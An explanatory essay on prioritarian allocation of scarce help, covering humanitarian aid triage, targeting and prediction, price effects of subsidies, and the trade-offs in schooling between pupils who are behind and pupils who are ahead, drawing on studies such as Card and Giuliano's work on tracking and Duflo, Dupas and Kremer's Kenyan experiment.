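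A senior aid worker in Somalia told ALNAP that the system was taking resources from the "hungry" to help the "starving". The labels refer to a five-phase scale of food insecurity, on which phase 3 is a crisis and phase 5 is famine. The worry was that places in phase 3 would worsen to phase 4 once they lost aid.

Treating the worst off first can be self-defeating if others become just as badly off while they wait. Suppose it costs $150 to treat a severely malnourished child and $50 to treat a moderately malnourished one, and 40 per cent of moderate cases become severe without treatment. With $6,000, an agency can either treat 40 severe cases now or treat 120 moderate cases and prevent 48 severe ones. If no money will be available later, the second plan leaves fewer children severely malnourished. But it also leaves untreated 40 children who may die this month, and an agency that expects new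 funds soon should probably treat them first. A prioritarian should consider how badly off each child will become without help, as well as how badly off each is today.

When aid agencies leave an area, the harm that follows can also go unrecorded. ALNAP warns that agencies tend to target places where they still have staff, so they may neither count nor help people in the areas they have left. Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, called the narrowed appeal "the tip of the iceberg" and insisted that the original appeal was still valid.

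### Finding the worst off or reaching more people

Agencies also have to spend money on finding the people they want to help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask when an office should improve its predictions and when it should simply see more people. They compare the two with the *prediction-access ratio*:

ratio = (extra share of the worst off found by seeing more people) ÷ (extra share found by predicting better)

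A ratio of 4 means the planned increase in capacity would let the office find four times as many additional people as the planned improvement in prediction would. The office should then expand capacity unless doing so costs more than four times as much as improving prediction.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They counted as worst off those who stayed unemployed for over a year, roughly 15 per cent of cases. A computer model explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Still, an office that saw the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the worst predictions would find 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed, nearly three times as many as if it chose at random.

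To find three-quarters of the people at risk, the office would have to see about 40 per cent of all jobseekers. With a model of this quality, seeing a larger share of jobseekers usually helped more than an equal percentage-point rise in the share of variation the model explained. Better prediction mattered most when the model was almost useless or almost perfect. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model.

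Extra capacity may be expensive because an office has to pay the additional caseworkers every year, while it may need to improve a model only once. The ratio also counts only the people an office finds. It doesn't measure whether the help benefits them, and the evidence from Kentucky suggests that people with the longest predicted unemployment don't reliably benefit most.

How much to spend on finding poor people also depends on how much priority the poorest should get. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. A short survey to estimate a household's poverty cost $13 and a grant was worth $100, so the money for one grant could instead pay for nearly eight surveys. When the aim was to reach as many people below the poverty line as possible, the programme did best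 by expanding surveys and grants together.

The answer changed when the researchers used a measure on which a dollar counts eight times as much for someone with half the consumption. The programme then did best by spending much of its early budget on surveys. A grant to someone just below the poverty line counts as a success on the first measure, but on the second it does much less good than a grant to someone destitute. Strong prioritarians therefore have more reason than others to pay for good information, even though it leaves less money to give away.

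Choosing whole villages or neighbourhoods is cheaper than assessing each household. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, show mathematically that it also tends to be more efficient when budgets are small, data is expensive and individual hardship is hard to predict. It works best where areas differ greatly, because an address then reveals a lot about need. A grant for everyone in a village also avoids marking out any one family as poor.

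### Gaps between groups that a ranking creates

Even an accurate ranking can leave some groups with much better chances than others. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, illustrate this with October 2024 figures on shelter residents in a large North American city. If the city offered permanent housing to families before single adults, the rule would favour refugees without mentioning them, because they are more likely than other shelter residents to be there with their families.

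If there is housing for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, 5.5 per cent of refugees get it, compared with 4.4 per cent of everyone else. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance is 26 per cent higher. When Moon and Guha instead reserved 70 per cent of the housing for families and 30 per cent for single adults, this relative difference fell to 13 per cent.

Scarcity can make such ratios very large. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If both shares rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points. Moon and Guha suggest that officials may look at the small gap in percentage points while people waiting for a home feel the ratio.

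A large ratio isn't necessarily unfair. If families suffer more in shelters, refugees are favored because more of them are in greater need, and reserving places for single adults means passing over some worse-off families. But if officials have put families first only out of habit, the ratio shows which groups lose out as a result. The case for a strict ranking is also weak when people just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same needs, as they often do.

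### When help raises prices

People who miss out on help may also have to pay more for what they buy. Suppose a village gets exactly 100 eggs a week at $1 each. Poor households spend a total of $20 a week on eggs and rich households spend a total of $80, whatever the price. The government then offers coupons that take 10 per cent off.

| Who gets coupons | Price before discount | Eggs for poor households | Eggs for rich households |
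|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.00 | 20 | 80 |
| Everyone | $1.11 | 20 | 80 |
| Poor households only | $1.02 | 21.7 | 78.3 |

When the supply of eggs is fixed and everyone has a discount coupon, the price rises until it cancels the discount, and the sellers keep all the government's money. When only the poor have coupons, they gain 1.7 eggs and the rich get fewer. If farmers can easily supply more eggs, the price hardly rises, and coupons for everyone can benefit everyone.

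In *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium*, Park (2026) works out that whether coupons should go to everyone or only to poorer people depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 per cent. In a simple version with two groups that spend the same share of their income on the good, coupons for everyone are best if the elasticity is at least 1. If it is 0.5, coupons should go only to the poorer group when its income is less than about a third of the richer group's.

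Park applied a fuller version to data on 1,058 households in the Philippines. With an estimated elasticity of 1.11 for eggs, the best plan gave coupons to a large share of households. With an elasticity of 0.1, it gave them mainly to poorer households, and with an elasticity of 7, it gave them to everybody. These results overstate the case for universal coupons, because the basic calculation assumes they cost the government nothing. It also leaves out the egg sellers, who may be poor themselves.

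The harm to people left out can be serious. Deon Filmer and colleagues, whose data Park used, found that a Philippine cash programme for poor families raised the local price of foods such as eggs and fresh fish. In villages where many families received the money, young children in families that did not receive it became more likely to be stunted. Those families were officially better off than the recipients, but some were probably only just above the cut-off.

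In Kenya, by contrast, Dennis Egger and colleagues found that GiveDirectly's grants raised prices by only about 0.1 per cent on average, and that households without grants also consumed more, because recipients spent their money at local businesses that could serve more customers. An agency working in a remote place with few traders should therefore be more cautious about cash than one near a busy market, or help bring in more food along with the money.

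### Whether budgets are really fixed

All these calculations assume that money spent on one person is lost to another. But some help may bring in new money and so displace less than it seems to. The British government makes a similar claim about its drug deal, which a spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) would improve access to medicines "without taking essential funding from our frontline NHS services". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government has budgeted for a £3.3 billion rise in annual spending on branded medicines by 2028–29.

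If the Treasury pays the whole £16.5 million for the drug in the earlier example, no patient loses existing care. But the Treasury could have given the health service the same sum for nurses or scans, which on Claxton's estimate would have produced 1,269 QALYs instead of 500. The objection succeeds only if the money was available for drugs and nothing else. That is possible, since ministers were also buying access to the American market. Even then, the money has to come from taxpayers or other public services, and they bear the loss instead.

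Charitable giving supports the objection better. Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm followed British donors through several major disaster appeals and found that the appeals increased total giving without reducing donations to other charities overall, although some of those donations came later than usual. A dramatic appeal can therefore raise money that a dull but more efficient programme would not have attracted.

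News coverage is a poor guide to need, however. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games, because the Games crowded it out of the news. A disaster during the Games had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. An agency that chooses causes for their ability to raise money will tend to neglect people whose suffering gets little coverage.

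In 1998 Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that programmes that help only the poor end up with small budgets because most voters get nothing from them. If a targeted scheme delivers 80 per cent of its money to the poorest fifth and a universal one delivers 20 per cent, the universal scheme gives them as much if its budget is four times as large. Korpi and Palme found that countries with more universal benefits reduced inequality more. But when Ive Marx and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer data in 2013, the pattern had largely disappeared, so the argument doesn't hold generally, though it may in some countries and periods.

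There is also little sign that donors give more to strictly targeted appeals. The UN narrowed its appeals to focus on the people whose claims are hardest to refuse, yet agencies reached slightly fewer people in 2026 than the 98 million they reached the year before. This is weak evidence, because governments were cutting aid for other reasons and might have given even less to a broader appeal.

When helping someone attracts new donations, a funder can subtract them from the cost. Suppose a charity spends £1 million on one child's treatment, and her story brings in £400,000. If all of that comes from people who would otherwise have given nothing, the treatment displaces £600,000 of other help. If half of it would have gone to equally good charities, the treatment displaces £800,000. The charity's own accounts would be the same in both cases.

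## Schools: pupils who are behind and pupils who are ahead

A teacher has limited time, and donations can't lengthen a lesson. If the teacher spends ten minutes helping one pupil with fractions, the other pupils don't get that time. Unlike a donor liver, a lesson can reach thirty children at once, but the teacher has to pitch it at some level. A lesson that suits the middle of the class may lose the slowest pupils and bore the quickest.

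### Early help and later help

Schools have to decide when to help as well as whom. Ooghe (2021), in *Prioritarianism in education*, divides schooling into two stages and adds up what a pupil learns in each:

final attainment = *E*₁(ability, background, early help) + *E*₂(ability, background, later help)

Here "background" mainly means what a pupil's family can provide. Ooghe assumes that more help always adds something, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. He takes two further assumptions from research on how children acquire skills. The first is that an hour of help does more in the early years, whoever gets it. The second is that early help does most for pupils from poor backgrounds, while later help does most for pupils from better-off ones. For example, a teacher can partly replace a parent who has no time to read to a five-year-old. By the time pupils are fifteen, lessons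 depend on specialised knowledge, so an extra hour of physics does more for a pupil who has kept up.

Suppose Maya and Leo are equally able, but Maya's family is much poorer. Without help, her attainment would be 20 and his would be 30. Early help of *h* hours adds 4√*h* to her attainment and 3√*h* to his. Later help adds √*h* to hers and 2√*h* to his. The school has 30 hours to divide. The table shows what each kind of planner would do, with Maya's figure first in each cell.

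| How attainment counts | Early hours | Later hours | Final attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 16 / 9 | 1 / 4 | 37 / 43 |
| Logarithm | 17.5 / 7.9 | 1.1 / 3.5 | 37.8 / 42.2 |
| −1/*w* | 18.4 / 7.3 | 1.1 / 3.2 | 38.2 / 41.7 |
| Maximin | 21.4 / 5.0 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 39.7 / 39.7 |

All four planners give Maya most of the early hours. She is further behind and also gains more from each hour, so a utilitarian has no reason to object. Later, the utilitarian gives Leo four times as many hours as Maya. Even the planner who follows maximin gives Leo more of the later hours, because bringing Maya level took fewer hours when she was young. With these invented numbers, closing the gap completely lowers the total by less than one unit out of 80.

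Ooghe's general results are similar. Utilitarians, prioritarians and Rawlsians all favour disadvantaged pupils early. Later, utilitarians favour advantaged pupils, while strong prioritarians and Rawlsians could favour either group. Over both stages, Rawlsians and strong prioritarians do more for disadvantaged pupils, but utilitarians may not. For example, if later help added 2.9√*h* to Leo's attainment, a utilitarian would give him slightly more hours than Maya overall.

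This is much easier for a planner who starts when the children are five. A secondary school that starts teaching Maya at fifteen, after nobody has helped her, can't go back to when helping her would have taken fewer hours. It has to choose between helping her and helping the pupil who would gain more.

Low ability may need different treatment from a poor background, though Ooghe says there is little evidence on this. He assumes that teaching makes up for a poor background more easily than for low ability, and that in later years it hardly makes up for low ability at all. On these assumptions, a utilitarian does more about gaps due to background in both the early and later years. A Rawlsian, who wants to close both gaps, does more about low ability in the early years, when teaching can still help make up for it, and turns to background later.

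Suppose the best plan gives extra help to poor pupils and also to able ones, who gain more from it. Teachers can see which pupils are poor and which are able, but a minister who funds whole schools can see only family background. If children from richer families tend to be more able, the minister's two aims conflict. Ooghe shows that the minister might then give schools in poor areas no extra money, even though the minister and the teachers have the same aims.

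### Whether gifted pupils have needs of their own

American federal law defines gifted pupils partly as children who need services that schools don't ordinarily provide "in order to fully develop" their capabilities. This definition fits Barry's formula, in which a need always serves some purpose, and leaves open how much that purpose matters.

The best case for taking the needs of pupils who are ahead seriously starts from the fact that school is compulsory. A nine-year-old who already knows the maths her class will cover over the next three years is still legally required to sit through it. Unlike her classmates, she doesn't get lessons she can learn from, which is what school is for. She may also get used to succeeding without effort, and give up when the work becomes hard. Health services already measure severity by how far a patient falls short of the health they could have expected,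 and by a similar measure of learning she may be losing more than anyone else in her class.

But NICE compares patients with the average person of their age and sex, not with the best health they could have had. The girl has no shortfall by the equivalent standard in school. She also doesn't clearly pass Wiggins's test, on which people need what they must have to avoid harm. Someone who could have been a great mathematician and becomes a contented accountant has missed something, but isn't living badly.

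A pupil's potential also depends on how much help we imagine giving, since almost anyone would get further with a private tutor for ten years. And measuring need by potential can produce very unattractive results. Suppose the girl is at 90 and could reach 140, while a classmate with a learning disability is at 30 and could reach 40. By this measure she comes first, because her shortfall is five times his. Once he reaches 40, he has no educational needs left, even if he still can't read the label on a bottle of medicine.

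This seems a good reply to the claim that unrealised potential is itself a kind of deprivation. But gifted pupils can still have needs in school. Years of boredom and isolation are harms in themselves, and a child who stops trying because of them may end up badly off. Potential is also evidence of how much a pupil would gain from help. If the girl would learn a great deal from one hour a week with a good teacher, a utilitarian has a reason to provide it, and so does a perfectionist who values what she might go on to prove.

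Ooghe discusses a harder case, adapted from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. Two pupils are equally far behind, one with limited ability and a supportive family, the other able but from a disadvantaged home. Their teacher, Mr Higgins, knows that both would make the same progress with extra help. The second pupil is further below her potential, but Ooghe thinks Higgins should divide his time equally. Otherwise he would have to tell the first pupil's parents that their son will get less help because he is behind for the wrong reason, even though he needs it just as much and would gain just as much. This argument is convincing as long as the gains are equal. If the able pupil would learn faster, Higgins would have a reason to favour her, but it would be her greater gain, not her unused potential.

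### How people divide twelve hours of tutoring

Falch (2021), in *How Do People Trade Off Resources Between Quick and Slow Learners?*, gave 2,001 American adults a choice like this. Each divided 12 hours of one-to-one tutoring between a quick learner and a slow learner, both middle-school pupils of the same sex from poor families. The pupils were real, and two charities provided the tutoring for a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the decisions.

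On average, participants gave the quick learner 37 per cent of the tutoring time, and the median share was a third. About 70 per cent gave the slow learner more than half, 18 per cent split the time equally and 12 per cent favoured the quick learner. Most participants thought the quick learner would improve more with tutoring, so they were not simply trying to produce the largest gain.

For some participants, Falch then made each hour given to the slow learner take two hours away from the quick one. This raised the quick learner's share by about 6 percentage points, so people do care about the lost hours, but the slow learner still got more than half the tutoring on average. Telling other participants that the quick learner was highly motivated raised the quick learner's share by less than 3 points, an effect too small to rule out chance once Falch allowed for the number of comparisons.

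Of those who gave a clear main reason, Falch classified 70 per cent as wanting to reduce the difference in outcomes and 22 per cent as wanting to give both pupils the same time. Only 4 per cent mentioned getting the most out of the tutoring, and they gave the quick learner 71 per cent of it.

That makes most participants sound like egalitarians, but some may have been thinking about need. One participant in the first group said that the slow learner "takes more time to learn" and so should receive more teaching, a reason that doesn't mention a gap. Helping the slow learner both raises the lower level and narrows the gap, so the choice doesn't show whether a participant is a prioritarian or an egalitarian. Falch could tell them apart by giving participants the option to make the quick learner's lessons worse without helping anybody.

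Falch also asked participants to imagine a quick and a slow learner who had finished their education equally far from their full potential. Nearly half thought the two would suffer the same loss in life, 33 per cent thought the slow learner would lose more, and 21 per cent thought the quick learner would. Participants who thought the quick learner would lose at least as much gave that pupil about 7 percentage points more of the tutoring than other participants did. Many people, then, regard unrealised potential as a loss but don't give it enough weight to put the quick learner first.

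### Who gains from gifted programmes

If gifted programmes mainly helped children who would have done well anyway, neither utilitarians nor prioritarians would have much reason to pay for them. The best evidence comes from a large school district in Florida. From 2004, any school with at least one gifted pupil in the fourth or fifth grade (roughly ages nine to eleven) had to run a separate class for that grade. Most schools had only a few gifted pupils in each grade, so they filled the remaining seats with the highest scorers among the other children in the previous year's state tests.

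*Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared pupils who narrowly got a place in a separate class for high achievers with those who narrowly missed one. Black and Hispanic pupils who joined the class gained about half a standard deviation in reading and maths, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 69 per cent of others. These gains lasted until at least sixth grade. White pupils gained little or nothing.

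This comparison would be misleading if the pupils who narrowly missed a seat did worse because the strongest children had left their class. So Card and Giuliano also compared year groups that had a separate class with year groups that didn't, and found no effect on pupils in the ordinary classes. The special classes were the same size as the others and used the same textbooks, and their teachers earned no extra pay. The special classes therefore apparently took very little away from other pupils, and even someone who follows maximin has no reason to refuse help that takes nothing from the worst off.

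The Fordham Institute's *How Tracking Can Raise the Test Scores of High Ability Minority Students* argues from these results that putting pupils at the bottom first is different from holding able pupils back. That is fair about this programme, but it would not justify one that moved the best teachers away from the weakest pupils.

Better teachers and stronger classmates explain only about a tenth of the gains. Card and Giuliano suspect that teachers expected too little of able black and Hispanic pupils in ordinary classes, and that other children pressured them not to do well.

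A later study of the same district looked at the pupils it officially classed as gifted. Children from poor families, or who were still learning English, qualified with an IQ of 116, while others needed 130. Card, Chyn and Giuliano (2024), in *Can Gifted Education Help Higher-Ability Boys from Disadvantaged Backgrounds?*, followed about 3,500 disadvantaged children with scores near 116. Those who qualified got a personal education plan, regular meetings about their progress and easier access to advanced courses. Just under half of the boys who narrowly missed the cut-off went straight from school to college, compared with about three-quarters of those who met it. For girls the difference was about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. (Psychologists had apparently nudged some scores up to the line, so the researchers also set aside scores right around it.)

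Oddly, the programme had no detectable effect on test scores. Card and colleagues explain this with a simple formula in which educational success depends on whichever of two skills is lower:

success = min(*C*, *N*) + other factors

*C* is cognitive skill, *N* covers traits such as motivation and self-discipline, and a child performs at the lower of the two. A boy with 80 for *C* and 60 for *N* performs at 60, so raising his *N* by 20 lifts him to 80. The same rise doesn't help a girl who already has 80 for both. Consistent with this, children of either sex who had shown less self-discipline and engagement in third grade gained more from being classed as gifted.

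Both studies describe able children whom ordinary schooling was failing, and neither shows that the most able children gain most. Results for better-off children near the 130 cut-off showed no significant effect on college entry, but they are less reliable because scores there were manipulated more. State tests may also miss much of what a pupil learns when she is years ahead of her class. Still, the clearest gains went to children who were both able and disadvantaged, and prioritarians and utilitarians can agree on helping them.

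### The level at which teachers aim

Schools can also change who gets a teacher's attention by changing what they reward. If a school is judged by the share of pupils who score at least 60, a teacher can improve its record by raising one pupil from 57 to 60. The record would not change if the teacher instead raised one pupil from 25 to 40 and another from 85 to 95, even though those pupils would have learned far more.

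The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that took effect in 2002, judged American schools largely in this way. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) examined Chicago test scores after the law took effect and after a similar local reform in 1996. Pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably, the weakest didn't, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach used the scores to infer how teachers had divided their time and didn't observe it directly, but the pattern is what the incentive would produce.

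The law's name implied that it would help the children who were furthest behind, but its pass mark gave teachers an incentive to neglect them. A poverty policy has the same fault if it only counts how many people cross the poverty line. Giving schools credit for every pupil's progress would remove this fault, and a prioritarian could give extra credit for progress that starts from a low level.

Schools in Kenya had an incentive to favour their strongest pupils, because they cared most about an exam at the end of eighth grade and many weaker pupils dropped out before they could take it. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2011), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, studied 121 primary schools, each with a single first-grade class of about 90 children on average. Each school got money for a second teacher and split the class in two. Sixty schools, picked at random, separated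 the higher-scoring half of the children from the lower-scoring half. The other 61 assigned children to the two groups at random.

After 18 months, pupils in the schools that grouped by attainment were ahead of those in the other schools, by 0.19 standard deviations in the stronger half and 0.16 in the weaker half. An overall advantage remained a year after the grouping ended. The weaker half's gain is surprising because they had lost their best classmates, and the same experiment showed that strong classmates help. Even children near the middle did about as well in the lower group as in the upper one.

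Duflo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a pupil learns less the further a lesson is from her level, and nothing from the teacher if it is too far away. In a mixed class, a teacher who aims at the best pupils leaves many others behind, while a teacher with only weaker pupils has to aim lower. Consistent with the model, pupils in the lower half gained most in basic skills, and pupils in the upper half gained more in harder ones. Teachers also turned up and taught more often in the schools that grouped pupils by attainment.

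Grouping therefore removed much of the conflict between the two halves of the class, without making either half worse off to help the other. It might not do so everywhere. These schools could form two groups because they had a new teacher, and they assigned teachers to the groups at random. Children in a lower group could easily lose out if their school gives them the weakest teacher or never lets them move up. Grouping also has less to correct where teachers already aim their lessons at the middle or the bottom of the class.

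Computer tutors let each pupil work at a different level, but stronger pupils may get more out of them, as they tended to from the online maths course that Agarwal and Gaule tested. A prioritarian should still welcome a computer tutor if weaker pupils also benefit, even if the gap widens. If the tutor lets strong pupils make progress with less attention from the teacher, the teacher can spend the time saved on children who struggle to use it.

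### Limits on elite schooling

Rich parents can avoid all these choices by buying their children more teaching. Brighouse and Swift's point about positional goods gives prioritarians a reason to prevent this. Brighouse and Swift add that keeping rich families in state schools might improve those schools, because these parents lobby for their children's schools and the children make helpful classmates.

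In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman accepts the prioritarian aim but argues that a ban on unequal spending would probably fail to serve it.

1. *Parents would spend the money elsewhere.* The case for a ban assumes that rich parents want to give their own children an advantage. The same parents won't donate the saved fees to a state school, where other people's children would get most of the benefit. They will hire tutors or move to an area with better schools.
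2. *Employers would look at something else.* They have to choose between applicants somehow. If everybody has the same schooling, they will rely on grades, awards or accomplishments such as music and sport, and money helps children acquire those too.
3. *The new contest would be more wasteful.* Maths lessons make a child more productive as an adult, and some of that benefit reaches other people. Cello and lacrosse lessons usually do much less for the economy. Poor children would be no better placed in the contest for jobs, and there would be fewer good jobs.

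Freiman illustrates the third step by supposing that a ban cuts annual growth from 3 to 2.75 per cent. A worker who starts on $25,000 would then lose almost $200,000 over a 50-year career, about 7 per cent of her lifetime earnings. He says he chose the quarter-point cut himself, because nobody has set out a ban in enough detail to estimate its effect. The cut looks high, because if it came entirely from having fewer top performers, Hanushek and Woessmann's formula implies that a typical country would have to lose about two-fifths of them.

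The first step is stronger. South Korea banned most private tutoring in 1980, but many families kept paying for it illegally until the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Ooghe also warns that richer parents may do more at home when schools give poor pupils extra help, though his main results don't account for this.

The second step goes too far, because poorer applicants could gain from a ban even though rich parents would keep trying to get round it. Freiman says that other credentials would absorb all the influence schooling lost, and that even a tiny advantage is enough to win a job. But a tiny advantage won't always win, because employers make mistakes and applicants also differ in talent. If £20,000 a year of cello lessons impresses employers less than £20,000 a year of schooling, rich children will win jobs less often than before.

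Nobody has shown with data whether that gain would exceed the loss of useful learning, and Freiman himself asks for evidence on how parents' spending would change. His argument gives prioritarians a reason to be cautious about a ban but, as he says, it doesn't count against generous public spending on poor children's education. A tax on private school fees could help pay for that spending while still letting rich parents buy lessons.
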